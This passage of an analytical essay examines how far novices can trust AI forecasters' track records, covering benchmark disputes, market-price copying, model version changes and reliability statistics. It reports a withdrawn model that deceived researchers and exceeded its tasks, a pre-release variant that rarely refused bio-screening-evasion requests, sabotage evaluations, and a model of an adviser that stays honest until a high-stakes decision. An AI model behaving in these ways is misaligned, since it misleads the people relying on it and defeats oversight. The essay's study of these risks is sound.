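Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has the most to lose if cheap AI systems predict equally well. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast* (2026), is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the statistical adjustment for difficulty described earlier.

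The institute accepts much of this. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The institute also has an interest in striking results, because they draw attention to its benchmark.

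People may also have improved since 2024, partly by using AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. But Good Judgment's objection does not apply to FutureEval, where the professionals answered the same questions in the same weeks as the AI systems and could discuss them with one another. That tournament also ended in a near tie, so ForecastBench's old baseline is probably not the only reason AI systems look so good.

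Good Judgment had earlier pointed out that success on the preliminary leaderboard could be brief. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. The institute replies that its own analysis found early rankings fairly stable, and by July 17 submissions were above the superforecasters on that board. The preliminary board covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment observes that the data sources for these questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the 2024 superforecasters could not.

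Novices who follow the leaderboard can also be misled by comparing scores from different dates. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts had not changed. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) attributes the drop to the scale, which the institute recalculates as harder questions are added.

### Copying the market price

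On market questions, a system can do well by repeating the market price given in its instructions. The institute found that GPT-4.5 did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly. Good Judgment argues that the top systems may be doing something similar.

Dominus, a pseudonymous author who has published the analysis code, tested this on 423,396 forecasts. The institute's scoring subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who matches the market gets zero and a better one gets a negative score. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, since that many tests would produce some apparent winners by luck.

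The 442 lost to the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the one in their instructions. Dominus slightly overstates this result by saying that they lost to the price they were shown. Someone who copied the older price would have lost to the newer one by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than copying. In a second comparison from the same analysis, which accounts for this difference, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard scored no better than a copier would have.

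Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with scores of −0.022 and −0.017. Dominus argues that the correction for 527 tests is too strict for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without the correction, both results are significant. A system that only copied the market price could not beat that price, so Cassi's system probably adds something of its own. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because these systems have tools and can look up current information. It says it wants forecasters to rank above the market only by outperforming it.

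The charge of copying market prices is therefore fair for most systems but probably not for the leader. Copying matters to a novice because most questions have no market. When the institute ran its own simpler models without showing them prices, they scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With prices they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 for simply copying the price. The leading systems can search the news and would surely score above 51.5 without prices, but their scores on market questions do not show how far above.

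### Conditional and causal questions

A person making a decision needs to know what would happen under each option. Questions about this are rare in the records, because only one option gets tried. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the institute tested conditional forecasts ("if A happens, how likely is B?") about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

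Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help with a decision. Suppose a country has a one-in-four chance of entering a recession before its next election. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a recession and 40% of the time otherwise, and the result has no effect on the economy. The chance of a recession is then 40% if the opposition wins and 10% if it loses. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who took them as a reason to vote against the opposition would be mistaken. The voter needs a causal forecast, which is an estimate of the difference the election itself would make.

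Researchers can score causal forecasts in a computer game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* does this with Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. In a pilot test, one model's Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions but 0.360 when it had to suppose that a civilisation had changed its form of government, which is worse than always saying 50%. The model scored 0.165 when the wording was conditional but nothing had changed, so conditional wording alone did not cause the worse score. However, the altered games may have been harder to predict, and the researchers describe the pilot as a demonstration.

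Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with the same game and eleven models. They compared the change that a model predicted with the change that occurred, using

1 − (total error in the predicted changes / total size of the real changes).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a gift of gold raises a civilisation's output by 10 and the model predicts a rise of 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. The score is negative because the model, though right about the direction, is off by 15, while a prediction of no effect would have been off by 10.

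Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main version of the test. Most predicted the direction of change better than chance, but they overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after trivial edits to the game as after important ones. A system with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules scored 0.13, so better results were possible. Models that scored well on ordinary forecasts did not reliably score well on these.

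A game is much simpler than a real economy, so the problem may be larger or smaller in an economy. Still, a novice who asks an AI forecaster whether closing schools would save lives should trust the direction of its answer more than the number. Alexander mentions a possible improvement in which an AI system forecasts every combination of ten relevant conditions, making 1,024 forecasts, far too many for a human panel. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

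### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have been much less reliable about AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list.

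A single miss of this kind is weak evidence, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and the superforecasters in the human tournament on existential risk had also underestimated AI progress. But some experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

One possible cause of these underestimates is a habit of expecting little change. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on things staying as they are, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions about elections and central banks, but not for questions about a technology that is improving quickly. A novice who wants to correct for the habit by raising AI forecasters' estimates of AI progress cannot tell from past errors how far to raise them, and developers may already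 have corrected for it themselves.

### Long-range forecasts of quantities

More capable models usually forecast better, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a type of question for which a novice would be wrong to choose the most capable one. They asked models for a range of possible values of a quantity and scored the whole range with the continuous ranked probability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability and their accuracy, which would be +1 if more capable models were always more accurate and −1 if they were always less accurate.

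| What the models forecast | How far ahead | Rank correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities in Freeciv games | 30 turns | +0.67 | 28 |
| Quantities in Freeciv games | 210 turns | −0.42 | 28 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | 29 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | about 28 |
| US house prices after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | 30 |

More capable models can forecast worse when something grows faster and faster and then stops. They recognise the growth sooner and raise the top of their range to follow it, so the top is far too high when an epidemic peaks or a housing bubble bursts. In simulated epidemics, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 in a series that grew in a straight line before falling. In a forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, one model's answer mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise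 prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no scoring hides errors like these. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of a disease today and 1,500 in five months. One model gives a 10% chance of more than 3,000 cases by then, and another gives a 10% chance of more than 300,000. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, both might give 90% and get the same excellent Brier score of 0.01. The second forecast would be useless to a hospital planning its beds. On yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, more capable models did better even at long range, with a correlation of +0.45 across 27 models.

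These results are about language models without search tools. In the real-world tests, the models usually saw only unlabelled numbers and had little chance to reason. Naming the country and start date made the more capable models better at forecasting COVID cases, and a hint that the numbers concerned an infectious disease nearly removed the effect for measles at 20 weeks. But models did no better when the numbers were identified as hyperinflation, and in the games the effect was stronger among models that reasoned at length. A complete AI forecaster might avoid the problem, but we can't tell from ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions. The institute, where Merrill and his co-authors work, planned to add questions about ranges in the fall of 2026.

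### What a novice can ask an AI forecaster

For example, one FutureEval question asked for the average American petrol price in April 2026, only a few months ahead. A novice with a similar question about next month can trust a leading AI forecaster about as much as a professional forecaster, because the record contains many questions of that type. But the record is little evidence that the system can give a good answer about whether a cut in fuel tax would lower the price, which is a causal question, or how high the price could go by 2030, which is a long-range question about a quantity.

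The question must be precise, even if it is only about next month's price. Good Judgment reports that when AI systems wrote forecasting questions in its trials, the questions relied on data that did not exist and left it unclear what would count as a yes. A novice should therefore specify the date, the threshold and the source that will settle the question. If a prediction market covers the same question, the novice can check the system's answer against the market price for free, though an answer that only repeats that price adds no information.

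The novice also needs to use a system like those that earned the record. Asking a chatbot for a probability differs from consulting ten selected bots that search the news and pool their forecasts. In the spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the team of ten scored −1.25. The best bot that used only a standard Metaculus prompt and a news search finished 18th out of 173.

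## Whether a record carries over to a new model version

A person who starts using an AI forecaster because of its record may soon find that the developer has replaced it with a new version. A version is one fixed combination of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions and tools. The new version often has nearly the same name as the old one, but it made none of the forecasts in the record. Anyone who relies on past success assumes that the same expert or system that gave the past answers will also give the next one. This is usually obvious with a human expert, but a novice has to check it with an AI system.

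### What a record belongs to

When a fund's manager leaves, the fund keeps its name and its past returns. If the fund buys shares by a fixed formula, the departure hardly matters and the record is still relevant. If the returns came from the manager's own judgment, the record is evidence of that manager's skill, not the successor's. A firm that replaces its staff gradually is in between, because the new people learn from colleagues before those colleagues leave. The record is evidence about whatever produced the successes, and outsiders often don't know what that was.

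Testers can change one part of an AI system at a time and see how the results change. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. According to MindStudio, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software used for every developer's model, and 99.9% with software built for that model. The special software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, according to R&D World. The model was the same both times, so each score depends on the software as well as the model's weights.

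Forecasting records have the same complication. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Cassi AI changed how its top-ranked system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026. If a log gives only the company's name, readers can't tell which version of the system made each forecast.

A developer can also have a track record of releases. Suppose a novice starts with no idea how often an update is at least as good as the version it replaces, and then sees eight updates in a row meet that standard. By the formula used earlier for rainy days, the chance that the next update will also meet it is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. The eight versions may have made 100,000 forecasts between them, but they provide only eight observations of whether an update is at least as good as its predecessor.

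### Trainees of proven experts

Goldman argues that credibility can pass from teacher to pupil. If novices have verified that certain people are experts, he thinks it plausible that the people those experts train have comparable information and methods. A novice could then trust a young astronomer who has not yet predicted an eclipse. The argument needs four premises to support trust in a new model.

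1. The old version's record shows real expertise.
2. The old version, or whoever gave it that expertise, also trained the new one.
3. The training passed on the abilities behind the record.
4. Nothing else in the new version's training damaged those abilities.

An old version with a good record did not necessarily teach its successor. The developer usually trains both, so the old version is more like an earlier graduate of the same school than its successor's teacher. There are exceptions. Zeeb (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI release to have its training supervised by earlier OpenAI models. Even then, a model that forecasts well may not be good at supervising another model's training.

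Goldman makes a similar point about people in a footnote. Some experts are better at training others, work harder at it, or set stricter standards before they certify a trainee, so a novice benefits from good information about the training programme. A medical degree is informative partly because some students fail. The nearest equivalent for a model is the developer's testing before release, which is informative only about the abilities it covers.

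It is harder to assume that unrelated training left a skill undamaged in a model than in a person. A surgeon who takes a course in hospital management does not forget how to operate, but when a developer trains a model to write better code or refuse more requests, the training adjusts the same weights that produce its forecasts.

### Reasons to expect inheritance

Successive versions still tend to have a lot in common. A developer usually trains them on overlapping data by similar methods, and has good reason to keep changes that raised scores. More capable models have generally made better forecasts, except for the long-range forecasts of quantities described earlier.

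Scores on some tests have also risen quickly. MindStudio reports that leading models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games earlier in 2026, that two later models reached about 8% and 30%, and that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%. During that period, anyone who assumed the next leading model would play these games at least as well as the last one would usually have been right.

Retesting is also quick. A new model can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, whereas a newly qualified surgeon has to wait for patients. People therefore need to rely on the old version's record only until they have results for the new one.

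A developer can also leave a version exactly as it is, which nobody can do with a human expert. Surgeons age, get tired and pick up new habits, so a surgeon's record comes from a slightly different person than the one operating today. All copies of an unchanged version share the same weights, instructions and tools, so a thousand users can pool the forecasts they got from a thousand copies, and the whole record applies to the copy the next user consults.

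Copies of a model share its mistakes, so a second copy's agreement with the first is no more evidence than a blind follower's agreement with a guru. A successor trained on much of the same data is only partly independent, so its agreement with the old version is weaker support than agreement from an unrelated system. Freezing a forecaster is also difficult if it searches the web, because someone else keeps changing the search engine it depends on.

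### What has changed between releases

Some changes between versions are large. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test involving requests for help with evading biological screening. With the separate safety filters switched off, a pre-release variant of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so this is not evidence that the public was exposed. But anyone who used the older model's record to predict the early variant's behaviour without filters would have been badly wrong.

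Users also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse in some ways as it became cleverer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a difficulty he had thought was over. He reports that most feedback was negative. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, but a rising average score could easily hide such a change.

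OpenAI never released the model in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) says in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. According to press reports, it failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

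The case offers evidence both for and against assuming that a record carries over. Soon after releasing a model it was proud of, the same company built a successor that was worse in a way that mattered. But the company's tests caught the problem, which suggests that some such failures are removed before customers choose among released versions. The tests concerned honesty and obedience, so GPT-6.1 Astra may still have been an excellent forecaster. A novice needs an adviser who is trustworthy as well as skilled, and a forecasting record measures only skill.

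Progress has been much less clear in judging proposals for research on AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals experienced researchers had preferred. To reach agreement, the researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test used only pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart, 92 in all. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models at general agent tasks, did little better than chance. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

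These results are too rough to rank the models. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the gap between 60% and 50% could be luck. The "right" answers are also researchers' opinions, and a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be correct. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models at agent tasks and had no visible advantage here, so a novice who sees a new version improve at one kind of work should not assume it has improved at another.

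### How a better model can make a worse team

A new version can be more accurate and still leave its users worse off. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people make 150 decisions with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. The participants learned where it tended to be wrong. After the 75th decision, some of them got an updated adviser that was right 85% of the time. They did better if the update stayed reliable where the old adviser had been, but if it made new kinds of mistakes, they did worse than they would have with the old adviser, because they had to learn the new pattern.

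For example, suppose a user has 100 questions and knows which 20 the old version gets wrong. The user works those out alone without error and accepts the model's answers to the other 80. After an update, the user does the same.

| | Old version | Update that fixes 5 errors | Update that fixes 15 errors and adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong answers that the user accepts | 0 | 0 | 10 |
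| Team's correct answers | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Both updates are equally accurate, so an ordinary track record would not distinguish them. Bansal and colleagues therefore measure compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. It is 100% for the first update and 87.5% for the second. In their simulations based on three high-stakes fields, training on more data made models more accurate but sometimes surprisingly incompatible with earlier versions.

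The harm in the experiment partly faded as people learned the new version's errors. But participants found out quickly whether each decision was right. Someone who asks for yearly economic forecasts might need a decade to learn a new version's weaknesses.

The same problem affects corrections for poor calibration. Forecaster D, described earlier, said 70% about events that always happened, so a listener could safely treat 70% as a yes. If a well-calibrated successor replaced D and the listener kept doing so, the listener would be wrong three times in ten.

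Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing, during training, mistakes that the old version did not make, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user, since a new mistake does little harm to someone who never asks that sort of question. In one set of tests, choosing the best method for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and new mistakes by about 13% on average, but the gains varied widely between users.

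### Replacing a system that has never failed

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A nuclear power station may replace a safety system that has worked for years with one that everyone believes is better. Littlewood and Wright note that assessors often weigh experience with earlier, similar systems informally. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what conclusions about the new system such experience justifies if the assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new system is no worse.

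Suppose an AI adviser has had no failures in 5,000 uses. By a standard calculation, explained in the next section, a novice can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.06% of the time. The novice is 90% sure that the new version is no worse and thinks that otherwise it will fail 1% of the time. Taking 0.06% as the failure rate of a version that is no worse, the estimate for the new version is

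(0.90 × 0.06%) + (0.10 × 1%)
= 0.054% + 0.1%
≈ 0.15%.

The 10% chance that the new version is the bad kind, which fails 1% of the time, accounts for about two thirds of its estimated failure rate. Another 5,000 uses of the old version without a failure would halve the old version's estimated rate of 0.06%, but would lower the new version's only to about 0.13%, because the 10% chance would remain. Testing the new version 300 times would help much more. A version that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, while one that fails 0.06% of the time has an 84% chance. If the new version passes them all, the probability that it is the bad kind drops from 10% to about 0.6%, and its estimated failure rate falls to about 0.07%.

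The 1% figure is a guess, and the estimate depends on it. If the novice sets no limit on how bad the new version could be, the worst case is that it fails every time, and the estimate becomes about 10%. A few successful tests rule that out. But Littlewood and colleagues show that worst-case reasoning can remain too pessimistic. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than 0.1% of the time, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 successful tests of the new system, the worst-case estimate is 0.104%. After 10,000 it is still about 0.1%, because the assessor has not ruled out that both systems fail exactly 0.1% of the time. To get a lower estimate, the assessor has to say how likely the old system is to have a failure rate well below 0.1%.

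A different shortcut is to start with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one, then revise them as tests come in. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can understate the risk, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be flawless or to fail 1% of the time. If the assessor believes the same about the new system, 1,000 successful tests practically eliminate the 1% possibility, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.00004%. But suppose the new version has reduced any 1% fault to a 0.1% fault. The smaller fault is much harder to detect, and a system that has it passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time. The expected failure rate after the tests is therefore about 0.03%, roughly 600 times higher.

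Littlewood and colleagues also explain why even an obvious improvement leaves some doubt. A programmer who fixes one bug may introduce another. A new component may match its specification better than the old one but make the system less reliable if the specification is wrong about what the system needs. Similarly, a new model version may do better on its developer's tests but worse at what its users want.

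Even if a system stays the same, its record may not hold when circumstances change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4. Its engineers wrongly assumed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the unit, and the first Ariane 5 was lost within a minute of launch in 1996. An unchanged AI forecaster can similarly fail when people start asking it different kinds of questions.

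### New versions arrive faster than records

ForecastBench's 50-day wait for a place in the main ranking is long compared with the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If someone had entered GPT-6 Astra on its release day, it would have been ranked for only 25 days before its successor arrived, and for even less time if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. A record on questions about next year takes much longer to build, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the version that answered them. Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public launch, and got updated variants partway through that period.

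A novice who insists on a version that has already been ranked will usually be using an older one. This does little harm when versions differ only slightly, as the leading forecasters now seem to on short-term questions. It does more harm when the new version corrects a serious fault.

### Ways to check an update

The most direct remedy is to retest the new version on unseen questions that resolve after its training ended, which avoids the leaks that spoil backtests. The tester should be independent, since developers' own figures can shift. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that, within about three hours, the reported rate at which the model made things up had changed from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. This increased the apparent improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said the changes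 were fixes to make the numbers its best estimate.

Even a retest with no failures covers only the situations that the testers thought to include. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Running both versions side by side reduces the work, because the novice can concentrate on the questions where they disagree. Suppose they give the same answer to 950 of 1,000 new yes-or-no questions. Only the other 50 can show which version is more accurate, and if the new one is right on 33 of them, luck is an unlikely explanation. The novice must still wait to learn the correct answers to those 50, but can see on the first day where the versions disagree. If nearly all the disagreements are about one subject, the novice knows to be careful with that subject.

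Keeping the old version preserves its record and whatever users have learned about its errors, but its knowledge goes out of date and its known faults remain. Users may also not have the choice, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Users can keep a model indefinitely only if they can download its weights.

In some industries, regulators decide what counts as an acceptable update. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval of a new medical device if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues say that such standards rest on an informal idea of "no worse" that nobody had defined mathematically. Repeated updates make this weakness more serious. If each update has an independent 90%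 chance of being no worse than the previous version, the chance that ten in a row all meet that standard is only 35%, so regulators should sometimes compare the newest version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor.

The Food and Drug Administration also lets makers of AI-based devices get a plan for changes approved in advance. The plan specifies what the maker may change and how it will test each change, and changes within the plan need no new application. This suits software that changes often, because the maker commits to the tests before seeing the results. It suits a general-purpose AI forecaster less well, because the developer can't list in advance everything people will ask it.

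## One-off decisions with high stakes

Suppose an AI adviser tells a health ministry to release mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, an altered gene that passes to nearly all offspring instead of half. The gene could spread through the wild population and end malaria in the region, but nobody could remove it afterward. The adviser knows far more genetics and ecology than anyone at the ministry. Nobody has released such mosquitoes before, so there is no similar past decision to judge the adviser by, and any damage to other species might take decades to appear.

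One-off decisions with high stakes are the hardest case for relying on a track record. The ministry cannot follow the reasoning, wait for the outcome or undo a mistake. It may still have a long list of the adviser's smaller decisions, such as which drugs to order and where to spray, all of which may have turned out well.

### What a clean record rules out

If an adviser gives disastrous advice with probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of n decisions in a row without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

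(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 good decisions, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%. An adviser with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once by now. One failure in the 1,000 decisions would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the stakes. If a bad spraying plan wastes $10,000, a 0.3% risk of one costs $30 on average. If a bad decision would kill a million people, the same risk amounts to 3,000 expected deaths. The 0.3% limit is cautious. A novice who began with no idea of the failure rate would estimate about a 0.1% chance that the next decision fails, using the earlier formula for rainy days. But lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million good decisions in a row, or 82 years at 100 decisions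 a day.

The calculation is based on the assumptions that the past decisions resemble the new one and that the adviser behaves the same way whatever is at stake. Decisions about spraying do not resemble the release of a gene drive, so the ministry again faces the problem of reference classes.

Tests of AI models for sabotage show how quickly these assumptions become doubtful. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instance. However, two of the models often refused to do the work, and a refusal does not show how a model would have behaved if it had accepted. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also used 297 scenarios of this type. If a model got through each of them once without sabotage, the upper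 limit on its rate of sabotage would be about 1%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the scenarios are variations on a few themes and so provide fewer than 297 independent trials. The institute advises caution, partly because the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The same limit applies to the most critical flight software, for which a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't show that software meets this target. By the rule above, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

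Engineers sometimes install several independently written programs and let them vote. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing the failures are independent would take as much testing as showing directly that the combined system has a low failure rate.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts out ignorant of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for that long again. In the discrete version, the chance that the next m decisions will all be good after n good ones is

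(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

An adviser that has made 1,000 good decisions has a 1,001/2,001 chance of making another 1,000 without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from earlier products. Adding this evidence to the test results supports stronger reliability claims, but not claims close to one failure in a billion hours.

A developer could run a million copies of an unchanged AI adviser at once and collect three billion hours of testing in about four months. The number of trials would then matter less than their quality. Someone would have to score each trial, and the simulated decisions would have to resemble real ones. For example, a simulated gene drive release tests the adviser only against what the simulator's makers know about mosquitoes and the animals that eat them.

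### Average accuracy and dangerous cases

A record can also contain many decisions but few dangerous ones. Suppose three advisers each judge the same 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Adviser | Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions wrongly stopped | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% |
| F | 5 of 20 | 3 of 980 | 98.2% |
| G | 18 of 20 | 60 of 980 | 93.8% |

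E approves everything, like the forecaster who always said "no tornado". F has the highest accuracy but misses three-quarters of the dangerous actions. If missing a dangerous action is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping a safe one, F's mistakes do more than seven times as much total harm as G's.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well seven language models predict whether an AI agent's next actions will be harmful, using recorded runs of office work and household tasks. Models with fairly high overall accuracy could still miss many of the risky cases, and some less accurate models detected risks more consistently. Several models also became much worse at detecting risks more than one step ahead, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. This is worrying for irreversible decisions, whose worst effects may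 come many steps later.

The rule of three over n applies separately to the 20 dangerous cases among the 1,000 decisions. Even if an adviser had caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. For a ministry that wants to know whether the adviser would recognise a disaster, the 1,000 decisions amount to only 20 trials.

A clean safety record can also come from doing very little. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a guard program blocked an agent's actions when it predicted harm. When the researchers reversed the content of the predictions, one agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its score for completing tasks fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A novice should therefore ask how often an adviser with no disasters has recommended anything risky.

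### An adviser with aims of its own

Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* considers experts whose interests differ from the novice's, such as a salesperson, or a doctor explaining why an operation went wrong. He distinguishes a record of success, which shows whether experts know their subject, from a record of integrity, which shows whether they say what they believe. Signs of poor integrity include faking data, hiding unwelcome results, repeating refuted claims and claiming expertise outside one's field. Guerrero thinks a novice ideally needs both records, since an expert may be brilliant but dishonest.

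A patient opponent can keep both records perfect until a decision is important enough to lie about. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a client repeatedly takes advice from someone who is either a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an opponent, who wants the opposite. After each round, the client learns whether the advice was true. Sobel's opponent knows the truth and chooses when to tell it, unlike the strategic forecasters in formal tests.

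In a small version with invented numbers, the client makes two decisions, each between two options that look equally good. The client gains 1 for a correct choice in the first round and 10 in the second, and loses the same amount for a wrong one. An opponent gains whatever the client loses. The client is 90% sure the adviser is a friend, and so follows the advice.

An opponent who lies in the first round gains 1 and, on average, nothing more, because the client then stops listening and guesses in the second round. An opponent who tells the truth first and lies second gets −1 + 10 = 9. So the opponent tells the truth in the first round, as a friend would. It is still reasonable for the client to follow the advice in the second round, but the honest first round is no evidence for doing so, and the client is still only 90% sure.

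A longer record can help rule out careless advisers without helping to rule out opponents. Suppose 80% of advisers never make mistakes, 15% are careless and give bad advice 1% of the time, and 5% are opponents who behave perfectly until a large decision and then lie. An adviser picked at random has a 94.9% chance of giving good advice on the large decision. After 1,000 small decisions, a careless adviser has almost certainly given bad advice at least once, but an opponent has not. An adviser with a perfect record on those decisions therefore has a 5.9% chance of being an opponent, up from 5%, and a 94.1% chance of giving good advice on the large decision, down from 94.9%.

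The main reply is that good behaviour costs an opponent something. In the small example, honesty in the first round cost the opponent 1. With n small rounds worth s each, followed by a large one worth L, waiting pays only if

L − ns > s, or L > (n + 1)s.

If 20 small rounds worth 1 each came before the large one worth 10, an opponent would do better to lie immediately, so 20 honest rounds would be strong evidence of a friend. Waiting is also risky for an opponent, because the developer may replace the adviser before the large decision. With one small round, an opponent should wait only if the chance of still being the adviser for the large one is above 20%.

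This reply works if the opponent also wants to do harm in small matters. But an AI system whose aims concerned only one large outcome would lose nothing by giving honest advice about spraying, so no number of honest answers would rule out such aims. How much a good record counts against bad motives therefore depends on those motives, which the novice does not know.

A second reply is that most bad advice comes from ignorance, haste or poor judgment, not from a plan. These faults usually show up in small decisions as well as large ones, so more testing does help find them.

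### What tests of current models have found

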